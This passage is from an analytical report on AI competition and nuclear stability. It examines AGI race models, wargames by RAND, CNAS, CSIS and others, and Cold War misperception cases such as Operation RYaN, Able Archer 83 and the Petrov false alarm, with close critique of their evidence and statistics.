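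The stability of mutual racing also depends on assuming that one racer causes as much danger as two. If the second racer added more than 16 to each side's losses in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

A second version of the model adds time. AGI may arrive in any round, and p is the chance that a round passes without it. In such a round each country earns C if both go slowly, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If countries choose their pace once and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

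((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(W − L) − c] < C − F

In the original example, the part in square brackets is 16 − 10, or 6. C therefore has to exceed F by about 0.67 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, by 6 if the chance is 50 per cent, and by 24 if it is 80 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, believing that AGI is close makes restraint much harder to sustain. C might not exceed F at all, because a country that raced alone could well have better products to sell before AGI arrived.

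Countries can also restrain each other by threatening to speed up AI development permanently if the other does so even once. This can work if AGI is probably far off and, in the meantime, careful development is better for both than racing. Each side must also be able to notice when the other has sped up.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In Root's first model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated interaction or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when Root adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated interaction can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but increases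 instability in Root's, so the results depend on what each modeller assumes about the rounds before AGI arrives. Neither model measures what real governments believe the payoffs are.

### What players advised when time seemed short

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The players advise the American president in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

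Players had to judge whether China's schedule was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own system. They disagreed about how much time was left to act, largely because they disagreed about what AGI was. Those who thought it would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

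Players' recommendations also depended on their views about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

All the players had received the same scenario, so the differences in their advice could not have come from the intelligence reports alone. This supports Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI matter a great deal. But the researchers did not randomly assign players to believe that they had one year or five. Players who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage, rather than becoming tougher because of that belief. A version that varied only the deadline could test its effect directly.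 Six runs are also too few to show how common any of these reactions would be. According to Girven, RAND ran 52 sessions across nine AGI scenarios in about a year, for more than 1,400 player-hours in total. At two hours each, that is roughly 13 players a session.

### An AGI that nobody can see arriving

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The case for preventive attack is strongest in the second phase, when the leader is about to become more powerful but the other side can still interfere. But CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable.

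Specialists disagree about whether this blurring would be dangerous. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, because states would have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

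Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would threaten a rival with total defeat. The example of the strait partly supports him, since A preferred to wait when B's power grew gradually, but A had to know that the growth would be gradual. Waiting was worth 36.4 to A and fighting 35, so if A had seen even a 6 per cent chance that B would make the whole leap within a year, it would have preferred to fight. The margin is this thin only because of the numbers chosen, and nuclear war would do A so much more harm that it would not be tempted to fight. Suspicion of a hidden leap could matter much more for attacks that would harm the attacker less, such as sabotage.

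Some analysts already take military action seriously. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres involved. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, along with better ways to track progress and a diplomatic channel with China. The exercise might well convince American officials that intervention would be a mistake, but Chinese officials who heard about it would have reason to wonder what the Americans had concluded. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

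### How much would a nuclear-armed state lose?

Fearon argues that a nuclear power need not panic about coming second in the race to AGI, because it would not be left defenceless. His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like it would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today North Korea's arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous, however many more tanks and warheads the United States has. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country with AGI could become far richer and still be unable to seize a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

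If he is right, L is larger than people who fear an AGI monopoly suppose. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, when L rises from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 8. This is below the original cost of 10, so mutual restraint becomes stable. CNAS also points out that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence.

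Fearon makes an exception for an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he regards mind control on that scale as fanciful. His argument also applies less to harm short of conquest. A government might fear losing its allies, export markets or hold on domestic opinion, and a nuclear arsenal would do little to protect any of these.

China may not see the race the way worried American analysts do. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to damage them. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr, most reports indicate that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and do not see a decisive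 defeat approaching. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead.

These are outsiders' impressions, and a convincing report of a breakthrough could change them quickly. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the race. But Japan's opponents did not have nuclear weapons when it attacked.

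## What happened when nuclear rivals misread each other before?

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to build a computer system to detect whether the United States was about to launch a nuclear attack. American officials knew little about the system, so they could not predict how it would assess their own forces' actions. This episode is probably the closest precedent for rivals who cannot examine each other's military AI, although the system did not use machine learning. Historians now have documents and witnesses from both sides but still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

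### Operation RYaN

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began Project RYaN in 1981. The name comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In a secret speech that May, Andropov told officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the speech, notes that there was no evidence that NATO intended one. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes RYaN as a joint effort by the KGB and East German intelligence, prompted partly by fear of a strike on the Soviet leadership. Soviet leaders of that generation had also lived through Germany's surprise attack in June 1941.

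These fears had some basis. An article in the CIA's journal called them exaggerated but "scarcely insane". The United States was planning more accurate missiles, and NATO was about to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Andropov told a West German politician that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America.

Part of this threat was imaginary, because the Pershing II could not reach Moscow from its planned bases. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House, Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, when it was actually 1,800. Assuming the longer range, the Soviets calculated that they would have about eight minutes' warning of a strike on Moscow, less than they had before they spent years improving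 their radars and satellites.

In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations abroad a list of things to watch, including air-raid shelters, blood-bank stocks and church leaders' activities. Other proposed indicators included full car parks at government offices, officials suddenly leaving dinners, museums moving their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Many of these would have been poor evidence of a coming attack, though the list also covered missile depots and communications lines, which might have revealed one. The KGB expected seven to ten days between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike.

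The computer model instead scored the balance of power. The advisory board reported that the model contained 40,000 weighted elements, drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45, below the 60 that the model's designers considered safe and the 70 they preferred, but above their danger line of 40.

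KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior, so they treated a low Soviet score as a warning. But the score measured Soviet weakness and included little about American intentions. Since the data covered the state budget, the labour supply and currency reserves, a weaker Soviet economy could have lowered the score towards the danger level even if American plans had not changed.

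The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. One partly censored passage of the board's review mentions a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo, the small group that ran the country.

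### How the search for warning signs fed the fear

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on it in London believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The London station still sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters, and some of its officers thought these reports might be part of the reason Moscow was so worried.

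Reports written to meet a quota are hard to tell apart from reports written out of conviction. If ten stations pass on the same rumour about a NATO base, an analyst who doesn't know where they heard it may count ten confirmations, ask for more detail, and receive ten more reports. The KGB also received money for 300 new positions to watch for a Western first strike, according to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog.

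The United States supplied some of the alarming evidence itself. American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace, turning back at the last minute. A National Security Agency history quoted by the National Security Archive says these operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". American agencies also used double agents to pass documents to Soviet intelligence. The FBI told the advisory board that some of this material could be read as implying that the United States intended to strike first. The people choosing the documents were adding false signals to a Soviet warning effort they did not understand.

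Soviet forces meanwhile cut the time they needed to fire. In early 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could launch within 20 minutes. Soviet planners also worried that a crisis might leave no time to consult their allies, so in 1981 the allies signed an agreement that let Moscow commit their forces to war without consulting them. Fear of a surprise attack thus left crews and governments less time to act, much as Horowitz expects fear of a rival's AI to do. New missiles on both sides would also have shortened that time.

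In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that other writers have greatly exaggerated RYaN's importance. He uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that the KGB was still running it as a research project from a scientific institute in 1983. That October, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Officials did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time".

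This is hard to reconcile with the board's account, in which the model had been running since 1979 and its results went to the Politburo every month. The two accounts may describe different parts of the work, since the score of national power may have been in use before the system for spotting attack preparations was ready. The directives to KGB stations are well documented, but there is little evidence that the computer itself frightened any top Soviet leaders.

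### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. In that year's script, Soviet troops had crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe. Unlike in earlier years, staff tested new release procedures and moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

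It came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada, where communists had recently seized power. Andropov, by now the Soviet leader, was too ill to appear in public.

The Soviet armed forces reacted in ways that the advisory board said Western intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. According to *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (Pickrell, 2021), documents released in 2021 refer to preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert level, Perroots answered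 that there was too little evidence to justify it, according to War on the Rocks.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow saw the exercise as a possible prelude to an attack. The British passed this on to the Americans, but the CIA's leaders dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda for more than a year, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. President Reagan took the fears more seriously. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended it.

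The board reviewed the episode in 1989 and 1990, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It concluded that American actions in 1983 might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought Perroots and his colleagues had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean.

The board mainly criticised analysts for choosing the most likely explanation and explaining away whatever did not fit. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and judge both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that the war scare was probably propaganda. But mistaking real fear for propaganda could have led the United States to hold another provocative exercise, while the opposite mistake would have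 done it little harm.

Miles argues that the earlier, calmer estimates were right. Much of the case for a near miss rests on Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram about an American alert, but nobody has found the telegram in the archives. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a genuine release order. The Politburo spent its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, on domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear use, and a government that expected the exercise to hide an attack would hardly have relaxed then.

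Some of the evidence can support either side. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Miles quotes this as a sign that Andropov thought the Americans understood the risks. The National Security Archive also quotes the end of the remark, "Maybe I am wrong", and takes it to mean that he considered an attack possible. Several former Soviet officials later said they had never feared an attack, but generals may not want to admit that an exercise frightened them.

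Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that the Politburo was close to ordering a strike in November 1983. The National Security Archive, which believes the scare was real, also finds no sign of an imminent launch. The broader Soviet fear of a first strike is harder to dismiss. A CIA (1997) study judged it closer to genuine than to staged. Eight days after the exercise ended, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote publicly that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from preparations for an attack. The greater danger may have been at the air bases. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real American forces preparing during an exercise that some of them already distrusted.

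### Perimeter and the problem of a secret deterrent

Soviet leaders also worried that no one would be alive to order retaliation. According to the advisory board, probably no more than three politicians could authorise nuclear use, and they would usually have ten minutes or less to decide. If they failed to act, the arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless". Between November 1982 and March 1985, three successive Soviet leaders died in office. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, hinted in print that the aged leadership might not be up to the task.

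Perimeter was a semi-automatic Soviet system meant to transfer launch authority if the leadership stopped responding. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, in most accounts, it would then send up communication rockets to broadcast the launch order to Soviet forces. He adds that the American system for sending launch orders was also largely automatic, but only after a person had activated it. Specialists still dispute the details, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the decision Perimeter left to the officer in the bunker.

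Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike. But it could discourage such a strike only if Americans knew about it. An American planner who did not know might have believed the arsenal was helpless, as the advisory board described it in 1990, and concluded that killing a few old men in Moscow would prevent retaliation. A first strike would then have looked safer than it was.

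Even a secret system might have reassured its owners, but it could deter an attack only if they revealed it, and revealing too much would have shown an attacker which sensors and radio links to destroy. A government that uses AI to protect its ability to retaliate would face the same choice. Its rival might also disbelieve any announcement of the system, since a state with vulnerable forces would have a strong reason to claim it had one.

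### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported a mass launch of American missiles. The system was about a year old and could give at most 25 minutes' warning. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, immediately and correctly decided that the alarm was false.

Accounts differ on what he did next. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he broke protocol by not informing his superiors. Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and Miles writes that the General Staff accepted his conclusion immediately. The last two accounts are compatible, and they place more people between the alarm and a launch than the popular version does.

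As designed, the satellites looked for signs of a launch and reported what they found. Petrov also considered how plausible an attack was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never missed a real attack. If Petrov thought the chance of an attack that night was one in 100,000, the alarm had only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If he had put the chance of an attack at one in 100, the same alarm would have been about 91 per cent likely to be real.

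A frightened officer could therefore reason correctly from the same screen and reach the opposite conclusion. Miles uses this point against the idea of a war scare. He argues that if the General Staff had seriously expected an attack, they would have challenged Petrov's quick dismissal of an expensive new system. This is good evidence about the officers on duty that night, but weaker evidence about the politicians, who were not asked to decide.

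Human judgement had failed badly earlier that month. The head of KGB foreign intelligence later said Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" that the Korean airliner was on a spying mission. Petrov's doubt was valuable because it happened to be correct. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might trust an AI system too much to have such doubts. But a better system would also raise fewer false alarms, so the net effect on the risk depends on whether the machine's error rate or the officer's willingness to question it changes more.

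### Fear of weapons that did not exist

In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. He wrote in his diary that it might take twenty years or more. Andropov replied within days that the idea might seem attractive to a layman but was part of an American attempt to acquire a first-strike capability.

Soviet-bloc officials feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of their arsenal and that the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that the United States never built, would stop the rest. The advisory board believed that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered roughly 1,500 warheads, about a quarter of the 6,100 it thought it needed. A shield that stopped nine in ten of these would still have let through about 150, enough to devastate the United States.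 But nobody in Moscow could be sure how good the shield would be, and planners had to think about the 1990s too.

SDI is a useful comparison for AI because the Soviet Union feared a future capability whose performance even its inventors could not predict. Reagan had announced the programme openly, so secrecy did not cause the fear. The fear damaged arms control talks and strengthened the case for more Soviet weapons, but it did not lead to an attack. Miles found that when Warsaw Pact defence ministers met in late 1983, they discussed the West's coming superiority at length without suggesting that NATO might strike first. However, the board cited one report that many officials in Andropov's time had discussed a desperate preemptive strike to "level the playing field". If they did, no strike followed, perhaps because the shield was two decades away and there was plenty of time to build countermeasures.

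The missile gap scare of the late 1950s ended better. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also far ahead in building intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In August that year, American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers from 50–100 to 10–25. Even that was too high, and the United States was well ahead.

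Better intelligence ended this fear because launch sites for large missiles are easy to photograph. Satellite photographs would not reveal an AI system's error rate. The correction also hurt the Soviet Union, the weaker side, because US officials now knew that Khrushchev had been bluffing and said so publicly. Some historians think this was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

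### How far the analogy holds

RYaN's clearest lesson for AI is that people can feed a computer biased reports. Headquarters asked for signs of an attack, and officers supplied them whether or not they believed them. A model trained on such reports would learn the same bias, and could then present the intelligence service's own fears as a precise score. In the cases of the Pershing II and the missile gap, governments also overestimated weapons that were much simpler than software and had parts that spies and satellites could examine.

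RYaN worked more slowly than a modern AI model could. Its reports came every two weeks, and five years passed between Andropov's speeches and the final list of indicators. A foreign government that obtained the list could have used it for years to avoid causing alarm. Engineers can change overnight what a modern model treats as suspicious, and a model connected directly to sensors could raise an alarm during an exercise instead of weeks later.

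Soviet officials also distrusted their own technology. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for missiles, and thought Soviet computers should be distrusted too. Officers may not feel the same distrust toward an AI system that has worked well for years in routine intelligence work, although experience could also teach them where it fails.

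The Cold War was mainly a contest between two large nuclear powers, but China now also has a fast-growing arsenal. Each of the three powers must estimate how far two rivals use AI, so there are six estimates to get wrong instead of two. A step Washington takes because of Beijing may alarm Moscow. If the United States bought software to find Chinese missile launchers, Russian officers would have to ask whether it could find theirs.

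The largest problem is that every crisis in the record ended without nuclear war. Suppose there were ten equally dangerous crises. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all ten would be about 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and still about 60 per cent if each had a 5 per cent chance. A record without nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence of which figure is right. But over another ten such crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 10 per cent at the lower figure and 40 per cent at the higher.

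The cases historians can study are also unrepresentative. Some remain secret, and others surface by luck. According to Slate, American defence intelligence officials said that a memo Perroots wrote about Able Archer was lost, but State Department historians later found it in a CIA file. Frightening episodes also attract more books and television series than dull ones. Warsaw Pact intelligence watched Able Archer in 1980 and 1981 too, noted that the exercises were growing, and did nothing remarkable. An estimate of how often rivals misread each other would have to include those years.

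## What do people do in tests when the rival's AI is unknown?

Researchers can study uncertainty about a rival's AI by giving two groups of people the same fictional crisis and telling only one group how far the rival has gone with the technology. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a test of this kind in early 2023 and described it in *Algorithmic Stability*. Players who did not know how good the rival's AI was responded much as the others did at first, but they hit back harder once a conventional war had begun. Only 29 people took part, so neither result is secure.

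### A crisis with one fact missing

All the players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, which had a treaty to defend a small country called Orange State. Purple State had a maritime territorial dispute with Orange. Green and Purple were both nuclear powers with a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones, such as the United States and China.

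CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Everyone received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, which were to protect Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed players learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The uninformed players knew that Purple had military AI, but not how Purple used it in its decisions.

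In the first round, each player chose three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24. The menu had six options of each type (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), graded from 1 (mildest) to 6.

In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. Players now chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's military network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

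In the third round, the conflict came close to full conventional war. Purple attacked Orange's leaders and main bases, then struck Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, airfields and ports. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces, and Purple threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. Purple's moves followed a script unknown to the players, so Purple escalated whatever they did.

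| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of first response | Over 60% of players combined several types | Over 60% of players combined several types | No |
| Strength of first response | 10 choices at level 1, 14 (36%) at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 (60%) at level 3 | No |
| Preferred target in Purple's network | Decision-making | Weapons | No |
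| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | Rose in round three | Rose in round three | No |
| Conventional response in round three | Limited strikes | Stronger, more decisive strikes | Yes |

The uninformed players used mid-level responses more in the first round. CSIS interprets this as probing to find out what Purple could do and how determined it was. Overall, though, their responses were not significantly stronger than the informed players'.

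### Why the uninformed players hit harder

The informed players expected Purple's AI to detect small signals, so they thought quiet gestures would be enough while they looked for a way out of the crisis. They wanted more surveillance of the region, but worried that Purple's automated warning system might mistake it for preparation to attack. They decided that direct talks would reduce this risk. They also reasoned that software trained on past events would classify extra surveillance as routine, because surveillance is common and war is rare. But the software might still raise an alarm if Purple's engineers, afraid of missing an attack, had set it to react to weak evidence.

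Not knowing whether Purple was using AI led the uninformed players both to probe Purple and to try to calm it. They made more diplomatic approaches to Purple and wanted surveillance partly to learn whether it was using AI that might misread them. Some warned that Purple might respond to the surveillance by deploying forces to avoid appearing to fall behind, but the group judged the information worth the risk. The group also proposed outside mediation and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple.

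In the military rounds, the informed players discussed attacking Purple's decision-making systems, partly to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They were warier of attacking data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. The uninformed players could not judge what an attack on Purple's decision-making would achieve, so they preferred to destroy the weapons Purple might use to retaliate. Some also thought cutting Purple's communications could make a bad algorithm worse by leaving it with outdated information.

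By the third round, everyone agreed that Green and Purple were at war. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a conventional strike heavy enough to persuade Purple to stop. CSIS says they meant the stronger response to make up for what they did not know about Purple's AI. This resembles the third step in the argument that ignorance leads to war, in which a state acts more harshly than it would if it knew more. But the uninformed players stayed below the nuclear threshold, and they differed from the informed players only after Purple had attacked Green directly.

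In their third-round discussion, the informed players expressed more concern about a limited nuclear strike than the uninformed players did, although the two groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly. The informed players' restraint therefore may not have come from feeling safer. Knowing something about Purple's AI may have given them more specific reasons to be afraid.

### How much can 29 players show?

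With about 14 players in each group, the game could reliably detect only a very large effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists. To reach that, the two groups' averages would have had to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If players' ratings of nuclear risk had a standard deviation of one point on the six-point scale, not knowing how far the rival used AI would have had to raise the average by 1.1 points. The chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which many researchers would call moderate, was only about one in four.

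The lack of a significant difference in perceived nuclear risk is therefore weak evidence that ignorance had no effect on it. Even if the two groups' average ratings had been identical, the data would have been compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction.

Small samples can also produce effects that are not real. CSIS reports tests of at least six outcomes: the type and strength of the first response, the choice of target, the perceived nuclear risk in each of two rounds, and the strength of the final response. If ignorance had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still come out significant at the usual 5 per cent level is

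1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The harsher response in round three is the only significant result of the six. It is also the result that theorists of the security dilemma would have predicted, which makes it more believable than an effect nobody expected, but another group of players would need to reproduce it before anyone relied on it.

The players also talked to each other before choosing. If each of the two exercises had one informed and one uninformed room, there were only four discussions, and one persuasive former general could have swayed everyone in a room. If each room had seven players and their answers had a correlation of 0.2, the 14 players in each group, informed or uninformed, would provide only about as much information as six people who answered independently.

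The pattern in the first round has a similar weakness. If all the choices were independent, a gap as large as that between 36 and 60 per cent would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But each player made three choices, and a player who likes mid-level responses will probably choose more than one. A correlation of 0.2 between one player's choices would raise that chance to about 7 per cent. This does not allow for the group discussion, or for level 3 being only one of six levels that might have stood out. The gap in the mildest responses, 10 against 4, would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time even if every choice were independent.

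The percentages do not quite fit the number of players either. Twenty-nine players making three choices each would have made 87 choices. If 14 choices were 36 per cent of the informed group's total, that group made 39, which fits 13 players. If 23 choices were about 60 per cent of the uninformed group's total, that group made 38 or 39, though neither rounds to exactly 60 per cent. Nine or ten choices are therefore missing, about as many as three players would have made. Some players may have left early or handed in incomplete forms. In groups this small, three people could noticeably change the percentages.

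### Ignorance or reassurance?

CSIS describes Purple's AI in the informed group's version as "known and balanced". If this means that intelligence reported Purple's AI to be about as good as Green's, the informed players knew both how good their rival's AI was and that they were not behind.

Players may have responded more mildly in round three because they knew how capable the rival's AI was, or because they knew it gave the rival no advantage. A player who learns that the rival has no advantage may feel able to limit strikes. But precise knowledge could also make the response harsher, since a player who learns that the rival is far ahead may want to hit hard before it can use its advantage. To separate the two effects, CSIS would have needed groups that knew Purple's AI was worse than, equal to or better than Green's, and a group that did not know. CSIS recommends testing more levels of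 AI, including a rival that has none.

The game also cannot support some of the broader conclusions CSIS draws from it, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS writes that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that this counts against seeing AI as inherently escalatory. But AI might have affected both groups' choices equally, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

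CSIS also concludes that the players did not fall into a security dilemma, since the uninformed group's opening response was not significantly stronger. But a security dilemma requires a rival that can react, and Purple's moves were scripted. If Purple had been able to respond, it might have sent more forces when it detected Green's surveillance, as some players feared, or it might have welcomed the offer of mediation and backed down. The game therefore tested how ignorance affects one side's choices, but not how the two sides might then escalate in response to each other.

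### When the hidden weakness is in your own command system

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger wargame about a different hidden threat, cyberattacks on nuclear command. Over two years, 580 people played in 115 teams of four to six. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though not all of it in security.

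Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong nuclear neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear strike. The researchers randomly gave some teams secret access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching, but nobody knew for how long. Other teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their system and that it was unclear how to remove it. Some teams had both the access and the vulnerability, and some had neither.

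| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the rival's command system | 41% | 21% |
| Access, and a weakness in its own system | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness in its own system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

All the nuclear attacks came from teams that could disable the rival's command system. None of the teams with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of losing control of one's weapons leads to preemption. Of the players on these teams, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

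Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more dangerous than uncertainty. The results clearly link the access to nuclear use, but overconfidence is only one explanation. The players had learned that the access would probably work. A reliable way to stop the rival from retaliating would make striking first less risky and lower the threshold in the example of A's president. Some of these teams may have reasoned correctly from the information they had. The number of attacks was also small. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21 per cent represents roughly six teams and the 11 per cent roughly three.

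Many of the teams with a weakness planned to give lower-level commanders authority to launch, or to automate launch, so that the rival could not prevent retaliation by attacking their command system. This fits Horowitz's prediction that states less confident of their second strike will be more willing to automate. One team with both the access and the weakness authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded, and planned to tell the rival so. Under that policy, a hacker, or a technical fault that looked like an attack, could start a nuclear war.

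The experiment is relevant to AI because a government that suspects its rival can find its missiles also doubts whether its deterrent will work. But Schneider and colleagues did not vary how much the teams knew about the rival. Every team learned whether its system had a weakness. Only teams with a weakness faced uncertainty, which was about how long the rival's access would last and how to fix the weakness. To test the effect of ignorance, the experiment would have needed teams that did not know whether the rival had access.

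The restraint may also be specific to weaknesses that could block a launch order. Some players said they held back because they doubted that the order would get through. One wrote, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". Software that tracked missile launchers would put the launchers at risk without blocking the order, which gives a leader more reason to fire them early. But the teams could have fired before the rival used its access, and none of those with only a weakness did. Their restraint therefore still counts against the theory that vulnerability leads directly to a first strike.

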